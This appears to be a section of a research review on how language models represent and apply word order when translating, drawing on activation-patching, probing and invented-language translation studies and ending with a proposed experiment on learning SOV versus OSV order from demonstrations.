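To find out which attention heads bring in the order, the researchers took the layer where it seemed to switch in each model: 11 in mGPT, 15 in Aya Expanse and 14 in Llama 3. They patched each head in that layer separately and compared its effect on a word *t* with the average over all the layer's heads, *H*:

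$$R(h,t) = \frac{P(t \mid \text{patch } h)}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h' \in H} P(t \mid \text{patch } h')}$$

If patching one head gives "verte" a probability of 6% and the average over the heads is 2%, then *R* is 3.

One head stood out in each of the larger models: head 25 of layer 14 (H14.25) in Llama 3 and head 0 of layer 15 (H15.0) in Aya Expanse. Their ratios were above 1 for every word that matched the donor's order, and reached about 3 to 5. Both heads also slightly favored the donor's language. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads. The strongest, H11.2 and H11.7, had ratios of about 1.44 and 1.27, and H11.2 also influenced the language.

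A ratio does not measure absolute size. A head that raises the probability of "verte" from 0.1% to 0.3% while the others have no effect also has a ratio close to 3. The search also covered only one layer per model and only noun phrases. For noun phrases, the gain for order alone peaks at layer 7 in mGPT and layer 11 in Aya Expanse, and neither layer was searched. Other heads may matter as much, especially for verbs and objects.

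### Languages that share an order

French puts the noun before the adjective and Dutch puts it after, so a head that seems to carry "adjective first" might simply carry "Dutch". To test this, the researchers replaced the head's output in a base prompt with its average output for another target language. For a base prompt with French as the target, the average could come from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, or from German, which doesn't. If the head carries only word order, the Vietnamese average should make little difference, but the German average should shift the model's choice between noun and adjective.

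They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before the patch, *P*, and after it, *Q*:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the noun has a probability of 80% and the adjective 20% before the patch. If the patch changes these to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.026. If it changes them to 90% and 10% instead, the divergence is about 0.044. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities stay the same, and it doesn't show which word became more likely.

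The divergence between noun and adjective was consistently higher when the two languages had different word orders than when they had the same one. The same measure, applied to the choice between languages, stayed low throughout. The effects were small, as expected from replacing the average output of a single head, and were clearest in mGPT and Llama 3. The paper reports comparable results for the other datasets, although it selected the heads using noun phrases. This is some evidence that the same head helps place both adjectives and verbs.

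There were exceptions. The effect of order disappeared in Aya Expanse and Llama 3 when German was the base language. When German was the source, English behaved similarly as both base and donor. The paper suggests that English may have a more neutral status inside these models, but Dutch, which is closely related to German and English, followed the general pattern.

Cosine similarity showed no clear grouping of the head's average outputs by word order. If the head sent one signal for "noun first" and another for "adjective first", those outputs should have been more alike for languages that share an order. Lasnier and colleagues' top language head, by contrast, had very similar outputs for translation directions with the same target language. The paper concludes that the order heads share a function even though their outputs have no shared geometry.

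Cosine similarity could miss a shared signal that makes up only a small part of the output. A more sensitive test would be to train a linear probe to separate the head's outputs for French and Italian from those for Dutch and German, then apply it to Vietnamese and Chinese. If it classified those correctly, the outputs would contain a common signal for word order.

### Could the language determine the order?

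In all three datasets, the target language completely determines the word order, as the paper acknowledges. This allows a simpler explanation than "order before language", in which a single language signal affects word order sooner than it affects vocabulary.

A single signal for language could change the word order before it changes the language, without any separate signal for order. For example, the signal might range from 0 for French to 1 for Dutch. The model might put the adjective first once the signal exceeds 0.3, but write Dutch words only once it exceeds 0.7, because the French text already in the prompt favors French words. A patch at layer 14 that raises the signal to 0.5 would then make the model write the French adjective "verte" first.

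Language information seems to be available early enough. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied whole-sentence translation with five demonstrations. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's state from the successful prompt into the failing one. For comparison, they instead copied in the state from an unrelated sentence or the average state over many sentences, neither of which could supply the right content.

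In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, patches from prompts with English as the target began to switch the output to English over layers 10 to 13. Patches from the unrelated sentence worked almost as well as those from the matching one, so they mostly carried information about the language. Information about the particular sentence became usable at layer 14. The same two steps occurred one layer apart in Gemma 3 4B (layers 16 and 17) and Qwen3.5 9B (layers 18 and 19).

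So a signal for English can reach the last token just before layer 14, where Llama 3's word order changes. This might also explain the exception in the clause data. With the three donor languages that put the verb next, including English, order and language peaked at the same layer. With Turkish and Japanese, which put the object next, language peaked two layers after order.

The early signal is only part of the explanation, because it favors English and carries little information about other languages. Qian and Scherrer found that the choice between closely related targets, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, took effect only at layer 24 in Llama 3.1. This late stage is harder to interpret, since patches in Gemma changed the language of at most 12% of outputs for that pair. It also comes after content, whereas Dumas and colleagues and *Separating Syntax from Language* both place content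 last. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since Qian and Scherrer's end before the translation begins, while those in *Separating Syntax from Language* already contain its first words.

The comparison of same-order languages answers part of the objection. If H14.25 simply made later layers produce Vietnamese, inserting its average output from Vietnamese prompts into a French translation should have made Vietnamese words more likely, and it didn't. But the French text and the other heads may keep the output in French regardless of this head. Later layers could also turn separate signals for French and Vietnamese into the same word order. Replacing one signal with the other would then leave the order unchanged, and the signals would have no reason to look alike, which is what the researchers found. The comparison shows that the head's effect depends on word order, but not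 that its output represents word order independently of language.

It also covers only single heads. The layer numbers for order, language and content come from patching whole layers, and in those patches the base and donor languages always differ in word order. Patching whole layers from Vietnamese into French would show how much changing the language affects the choice between noun and adjective when the word order stays the same.

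Another possible explanation is that a head uses the demonstration as a template. The demonstration has the same structure as the query, and its translation shows which kind of word follows "la" or "kadın". The head could therefore promote a noun or a verb without representing the language or its general word order. It would also pass the comparison of same-order languages, since Vietnamese and French demonstrations both continue with a noun. Repeating the patches without a demonstration, or with one of a different structure, would test this explanation.

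### When the order depends on the words

A better test would vary the word order within one language, as Greek allows. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) gave a Greek-tuned, 8-billion-parameter Llama model relative clauses with the subject either before or after the verb. A classifier could already tell the two orders apart in the early layers, but it did so best in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last ones. The classifier used only four summary statistics of the hidden states, so the information was fairly easy to find.

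They also trained a classifier on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to earlier layers, where it labeled 99.3% of the verb-first clauses as subject-first. They take this as a sign that late layers convert sentences toward the usual order. But the classifier also labeled 98.0% of the subject-first clauses as subject-first, for an overall accuracy of 49.3%, so a general shift in the statistics between layers could explain the result. The model was also only reading these sentences and did not have to choose a word order for a translation. The sentences could still be used to study translation, because a prompt could include Greek demonstrations in either order, and a patch between two such prompts would change the order without changing the language.

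In French, word order varies with the adjective. Most adjectives follow the noun, as in "la voiture verte", but some usually precede it, as in "la petite voiture" ("the small car"). The noun-phrase dataset includes only adjectives that follow the noun. To place both kinds correctly, a model has to use information about the adjective before it settles the order, so it can't always leave all of the content until last.

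The word that should follow the subject in Turkish depends on whether the clause has an object. In the translation of "the woman closes the window", "kadın" should be followed by the object, but in the translation of "the woman sleeps", it should be followed by the verb. Every clause in the dataset has an object, so a model could follow the rule "noun next" without checking for one. If the dataset mixed both kinds of clause, the model would need some information about the source verb at "kadın" to get the order right. The sequence in which the model settles order, then language, then content may therefore apply only to prompts where the word order is always the same, rather than to translation in general.

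### "Object next" is not the label "object"

Even if the model does represent word order separately, the patches reveal a decision about the next word. They don't reveal a record of which noun is the object. The two can change independently:

| Point in the translation | Next in Turkish | Next in Russian | Role of "window" |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the subject | object | verb | object |
| after the second main word | verb | object | object |

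"Window" is the object of the English sentence in every row, for both target languages. What comes next depends on the target language and changes with each word the model writes. A patch from Russian into Turkish that makes "kapatır" more likely changes the second column but not the last.

The label and the "object next" information may also sit at different tokens. The label would most naturally be at "window" or at a later English token with access to the whole clause, while "object next" has to be available at "kadın". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction between features that respond mainly to the input and features that mainly affect the output. A feature that is active on objects in the English sentence won't necessarily make the model write an object when a researcher turns it on at "kadın".

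Studies of other tasks have found that models can represent information about a word well before it affects the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks for a country's capital or a word's plural, information about the country or word is available early at its own token but determines the prediction at the final token only in late layers. The relation, such as "capital of", takes effect at the final token much earlier. Zhang and McCoy saw a comparable shift from the subject noun to the final token when models had to restate an active sentence as a passive one. A translation model could likewise identify "window" as the object early, in the source sentence, and use that information only after the word order calls for an object at "kadın".

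The clause data can't show whether the signal at "kadın" labels the next noun's grammatical role, because the signal could be "noun next" combined with a head that copies the last noun. The content patches can't show this either, because they replace the whole clause and never swap the subject and object. Patching between "the woman sees the child" and "the child sees the woman", both translated into Turkish, would test for a role label, since the sentences differ only in the roles of the two nouns.

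A further experiment could test whether the order heads influence the heads that find the source word. If H14.25 signals that an object comes next, replacing its output at "kadın" with its average from Russian prompts should make an alignment head in a later layer attend less to "window" and more to "closes". If the next word changes but the attention doesn't, the order signal affects the choice of word in some other way.

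## Translating into invented languages

When a model translates "the woman closes the window" into Turkish and puts the object before the verb, it may have learned that order from the demonstrations, or it may have learned it in training and used the demonstrations only to recognize Turkish. The translation is the same either way. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) points out that training data is so vast that researchers can't tell how much of a language a model already knows, directly or through related languages.

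An invented language avoids this problem because the researcher makes up the words, chooses the word order and puts everything the model needs in the prompt. The model can still rely on habits from training, though. If the invented language uses English word order, the model can get the order right just by keeping it, so the test needs a different order.

Unfamiliar words may also be hard to process. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave Pythia models tasks made of random tokens, such as copying the token at a certain position in a sequence. The models could follow patterns they were unlikely to have memorized, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. A low score in an invented language can therefore result from its unfamiliar words rather than its grammar.

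### One grammar for two languages

A synchronous context-free grammar is a set of rules that builds a sentence in two languages at the same time. Each rule replaces a symbol with a pair, one half for each language. Three rules are enough to turn English subject–verb–object order into subject–object–verb order:

$$\begin{aligned} S &\to \langle NP\ VP,\ \ NP\ VP \rangle \\ VP &\to \langle V\ NP,\ \ NP\ V \rangle \\ NP &\to \langle \text{the } N,\ \ N \rangle \end{aligned}$$

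*S* stands for a sentence, *NP* for a noun phrase and *VP* for a verb phrase. *N* and *V* are a noun and a verb from a word list, which pairs "woman" with "mipo", "window" with "tasu" and "closes" with "rilek". Applying the rules in turn gives:

| Step | English | Invented language |
|---|---|---|
| first rule | NP VP | NP VP |
| second rule | NP V NP | NP NP V |
| third rule, twice | the N V the N | N N V |
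| word list | the woman closes the window | mipo tasu rilek |

Changing the second rule to ⟨V NP, V NP⟩ would give "mipo rilek tasu", which has the English order. Keeping the original second rule and changing the first to ⟨NP VP, VP NP⟩ would give "tasu rilek mipo", with the object first. A researcher can therefore change the word order without changing the vocabulary.

### Translating from a grammar alone

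*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, April 2026) used such grammars to test three GPT-5 models from OpenAI and three Gemma 3 models from Google. A program generated the vocabulary of both languages. Each prompt explained the notation, listed the whole grammar and gave one sentence to translate, with no example translations. In one prompt, the sentence was "sirlob rofxew livhuj". Its grammar puts the object first and the subject last, so the correct translation is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj", where "vacfaq" translates "livhuj".

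The grammars had 25 to nearly 10,000 rules, and the sentences had 3 to 50 words. In translation from subject–verb–object to subject–object–verb order, GPT-5 got 96.7% of sentences exactly right with 57 rules, but only 48.7% with 8,037. GPT-5-mini fell from 97.5% to 1.3%. Most of the extra rules in the larger grammars appear to be word pairs, so adding rules mainly tests how well a model finds words in a long list. Sentence length mattered less, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 95.0% for the shortest group of sentences to 73.4% for the longest.

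Petty and colleagues found that the target word order made no significant difference to GPT-5. Their results for the weaker models are quite different. These are the percentages of exact translations with the smallest grammar in the word-order test, which had 46 rules. The last column gives the percentage of translations into SOV that had all the right words, in any order:

| Model | Into SVO | Into SOV | Into OVS | Into SOV, any order |
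|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.2 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 |

GPT-5-nano usually found the right words but put them in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B never produced an exact translation when the word order changed, at any grammar size or sentence length. The two smaller Gemma models failed even when the order stayed the same. GPT-5-mini also had some trouble with reordering. With 826 rules, 73.3% of its translations into SOV had the right words, but only 55.0% had them in the right order.

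Longer sentences make reordering harder because the object can be a whole clause. With English words in subject–object–verb order, "the woman knows that the child closes the window" becomes "woman that child window closes knows". The model has to apply the rule to both the inner and the outer clause. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5-nano correctly translated 22.3% of the shortest sentences into this order, but none of those with around 20 words or more.

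GPT-5 may have succeeded without holding all three roles in its hidden states at once. The prompt invited the models to label the words and build a parse tree in writing before answering, so GPT-5 could have applied the rules one at a time. Researchers can't inspect its hidden states because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. The weights of the Gemma 3 models are available, but those models couldn't do the reordering.

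Verb agreement seemed to make translation much harder. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 scored 99.6% when neither language marked agreement, about 40% when only one did, and 44.6% when both did. However, when only the source language marked agreement, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had identical scores on four grammar sizes (40.0%, 42.1%, 42.1% and 31.2%), although GPT-5-mini was much weaker with large grammars in the other tests. Something in the test sentences may therefore have limited both models.

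The agreement test also can't show whether the models found the subject. When only the target language marked agreement, Petty and colleagues accepted any form of the verb, even one that didn't match the subject.

GPT-5's most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving source words untranslated and omitting words. Scores based on text overlap would have hidden much of the weaker models' trouble with word order. GPT-5-nano scored 12.1% in the table but 84% on chrF++, a common measure that compares short strings of characters and words.

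Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemma 3 and would probably do better, but no later study seems to have repeated this test on them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) reported a related test on older models such as GPT-4o. It described fictional languages in English, without examples, and some models produced exact translations. Those languages combined several unusual features, so the scores don't isolate the effect of word order. *ConlangBench* (2026) tested 12 models on existing constructed languages, which the models may have seen in training.

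### Word lists, grammar rules and parallel sentences

Researchers can also make an unfamiliar language by disguising a real one. Marmonier and colleagues replaced the letters of French and Latin with other letters or pairs of letters, using a different cipher for each test item. In one cipher, "les grands chevaux" ("the large horses") became "cgçà harwdeçà jeugzorvàt". The words look new, but their endings still follow regular patterns.

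Every prompt for GPT-4o-mini listed the dictionary entries for the words in the test item. Some prompts added an excerpt from a grammar book, including its translated examples. Others added only those examples, so comparing the two shows what the explanations contribute. The table gives the percentage of correct translations when the model could reason in writing first. The clauses are disguised versions of Latin sentences like "equus piratam timet" ("the horse fears the pirate"):

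| Added to the word list | Plural nouns, into the new language | Plural nouns, into English | Clauses, into the new language | Clauses, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| parallel examples | 15 | 68 | 1 | 18 |
| grammar excerpt | 66 | 100 | 3 | 16 |

The explanations helped far more than the examples alone with plural nouns, but neither helped much with clauses. These clauses involve roles, because the ending of "piratam" marks the pirate as the object. To translate into the disguised Latin, GPT-4o-mini had to put that ending on the right noun. It almost never got the whole clause right, though it could also have made mistakes with the verb or the noun's plural.

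The scores for translating these clauses into English are harder to interpret. Marmonier and colleagues ignored word order when scoring the Latin items because Latin word order is flexible. They mention no exception for translations into English, so "the pirate fears the horse" may have counted as correct when the right answer was "the horse fears the pirate".

They also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions for disguised French. With the grammar excerpt, its average score for translating into the new languages rose from 9.5% to 62.9%. But its score on the Latin clauses stayed at 3%, so practice in applying French rules didn't carry over to marking subjects and objects with case.

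Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, disguised ten languages, including Turkish, Hindi and French, by swapping letters for others in the same script. They tested GPT-5.1 on whole paragraphs and added information to the prompt in steps:

1. a word list
2. three parallel examples similar to the paragraph
3. dictionary forms of inflected words
4. grammatical labels such as case and tense
5. a short description of the language's grammar, with eight facts about its word order

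Translation into English improved as the prompt included more information, but translation from English was hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Even when the prompt included all the information, an automatic judge gave 99% of the translations from English its worst possible score.

In one of these translations, the English sentence was "I hear nobody ask". After Bafna and colleagues reversed the cipher, the model's Turkish was "ben hiç kimse sormak duymak", literally "I nobody to-ask to-hear". The correct translation was "kimsenin sorduğunu duymadım". The model put both verbs at the end, as Turkish usually does, but left out the endings that show who hears and who asks. It may have taken the word order from the prompt, which described it.

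When Bafna and colleagues reviewed the outputs, they found that the description helped with the order of simple phrases, but less so in longer texts. They got better word order by first translating the English into a related language. For disguised Hindi, for example, they used Marathi, which has similar word order. Reviewers preferred the word order of these translations in all three languages they compared. This suggests that the model often keeps the word order of its source, so a source that already has the right order helps more than a rule about changing it.

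The two studies disagree less about grammar than they seem to, because their tests differed. Marmonier and colleagues used phrases or single sentences and supplied the relevant rules, while Bafna and colleagues used paragraphs and a general description. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models struggle to apply rules they already have. It used two real languages with little written text, Xibe in China and Chintang in Nepal, and tested translation only into English.

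One version of the prompt listed the relevant grammar rules. The other showed the same rules applied to the sentence step by step, with blanks for the model to fill in with translations of words and phrases. On Chintang, the step-by-step version raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 23.42 points out of 100, as rated by another language model.

The steps came from sentences that linguists had already analyzed, so they included how the words were related, such as which noun was the subject of which verb. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong, and translation improved less. Finding the grammatical roles may therefore be part of the difficulty, although the analyses also supplied much other information.

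### Attention heads that learn sequences

The translation tests measure only outputs. *In-Context Language Learning* examined the internal computations of small transformers that learned artificial languages from examples in the prompt. Each language came from a random finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states and writes a symbol at each step. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to predict which symbols could come next.

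In a model with eight layers and one attention head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which together allowed each hidden state to contain the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. If the text ended in "n h", it attended to every symbol that had come after "n h". This works like an induction head that matches two tokens instead of one.

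The head did not attend selectively to symbols that the automaton had produced from the same state, though it might have if the model had inferred the automaton. A simple model that reweighted counts of short sequences came closest to the larger transformers' predictions. Probes predicted fairly well whether two positions shared a state, so the transformers had some information about the automaton that this head did not use.

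Such a head could learn a word order from repeated words. After several translations that contain "mipo tasu rilek", it would predict "rilek" after "mipo tasu". But if the query has a new subject and object, that exact pair has never occurred, so the head would have to match "subject, object" instead of particular words. The experiment doesn't test whether it can. It involves no translation, and its symbols have no grammatical roles.

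### Having a representation and using it

Demonstrations might give a model new information about roles, or they might make it use information it already has. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues separated these two effects in a task about maps. They placed fruits on a hidden grid and gave the model a list of fruits in the order a random walk visited them. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. A few solved pairs at the end of the prompt showed which direction counted as "right".

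Each added demonstration was a complete problem of this kind, with its own walk, solved pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so a model couldn't just copy their positions. The demonstrations were like languages with the same grammar but different vocabularies. Across nine models, performance improved with demonstrations.

In three Qwen3 models, a linear probe on the hidden states identified which fruits were neighbors on the query's grid about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32. The models therefore represented the grid without any demonstrations, even when they couldn't answer the question.

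To test whether the models used this representation, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the hidden state of each fruit:

$$h' = h - \Pi\,(h - \bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state over all the fruits, and Π picks out the directions that the probe reads. The state loses what distinguishes this fruit from the rest along those directions but keeps its other information. They retrained the probe and repeated the removal several times, since copies of the information could remain elsewhere. Relative to removing random directions, this reduced the probability of the correct answer more when the prompt contained demonstrations than when it didn't. The demonstrations had made the models rely more on the grid, though not completely.

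Demonstrations also changed where the models represented the information. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on hidden states from prompts without them. A researcher using only such a probe could have wrongly concluded that the models don't represent the grid until they are given demonstrations.

Grid positions differ from grammatical roles, and Matsutani and colleagues note that other effects, such as ruling out wrong candidates, also contributed to the improvement. Still, their results may explain some translation failures. A model might identify the subject and object of an English sentence without demonstrations, but need demonstrations before it uses this information to order the words of a new language.

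### One vocabulary with two word orders

No study seems to have measured grammatical roles inside a model as it learns to translate into an invented language from demonstrations. A suitable experiment would use two invented languages that differ only in word order. Subject–object–verb and object–subject–verb would work well because both begin with a noun and end with the verb, so the model can't choose the first word just by knowing that a noun comes next.

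Suppose "mipo" means "woman", "gavu" means "child" and "telin" means "sees":

| Language | "the woman sees the child" | "the child sees the woman" |
|---|---|---|
| SOV | mipo gavu telin | gavu mipo telin |
| OSV | gavu mipo telin | mipo gavu telin |

The prompt would have to start with a word list. Without one, the model could interpret "gavu mipo telin" as an SOV sentence in which "gavu" means "woman". The demonstrations should again use nouns that aren't in the query.

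At the last token before the translation, a researcher could measure how strongly the model prefers the subject as the first word, after *n* demonstrations:

$$D_n = \log \frac{P(\text{mipo})}{P(\text{gavu})} \qquad L_n = D_n^{\text{SOV}} - D_n^{\text{OSV}}$$

Without demonstrations, the two prompts are identical, so $L_0$ is exactly 0. Any later increase comes from the word order in the demonstrations. If *D* is 3 after SOV demonstrations and 1 after OSV ones, *L* is 2. The demonstrations have had an effect, but the model would still wrongly put the subject first in the OSV language.

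Some queries should put the object first in English, as in "it is the child that the woman sees". A model that copies the English order would start the SOV translation with "gavu", while one that uses grammatical roles would start with "mipo". Passives would also separate the subject from the agent, as in the counterbalanced probing design described earlier.

The researcher would train probes for the subject, the object and the main verb at each layer, with a new set of probes for each number of demonstrations. Training each probe on both languages together would prevent it from finding the subject just by detecting the next word, which is the subject in one language and the object in the other. Comparing the subject and object probes with $L_n$ would help distinguish these outcomes:

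| Probe accuracy as *n* grows | $L_n$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high throughout | rises | demonstrations change how the model uses the roles |
| rises | rises | demonstrations also make the roles easier to read |
| high throughout | stays near 0 | the model has the roles but doesn't learn the order |

Removing the role directions, as Matsutani and colleagues did with the grid, would then test whether the model relies on them.

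Activation patching could show whether word order reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the chosen word does. The base prompt would have SOV demonstrations and the query "the woman sees the child". The donor prompt would have OSV demonstrations and the query "the child sees the woman". Both translations start with "mipo" ("woman"). If the donor's last-token state at some layer contains only "object first", copying it into the base prompt should produce "gavu" ("child"). If it already contains the chosen word, the output should stay "mipo". Neither prompt would normally produce "gavu" first, so producing it after patching would be strong evidence that the model represents the order separately from the word.

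Both prompts use the same vocabulary, so a signal for a known language can't explain the change. The same prompts could also test whether the word-order heads found with real languages respond to an order learned from demonstrations. They could also test whether a function vector built from one language's demonstrations transfers that language's word order.

The experiment needs a model with available weights that can learn both word orders without written reasoning. Gemma 3's results suggest that some older models may not be able to. The experiment should also include a condition that replaces the demonstrations with a written rule such as "put the object first". If patches from both conditions work at the same layers and can replace each other, the model probably represents a described order and a demonstrated one in a similar way.
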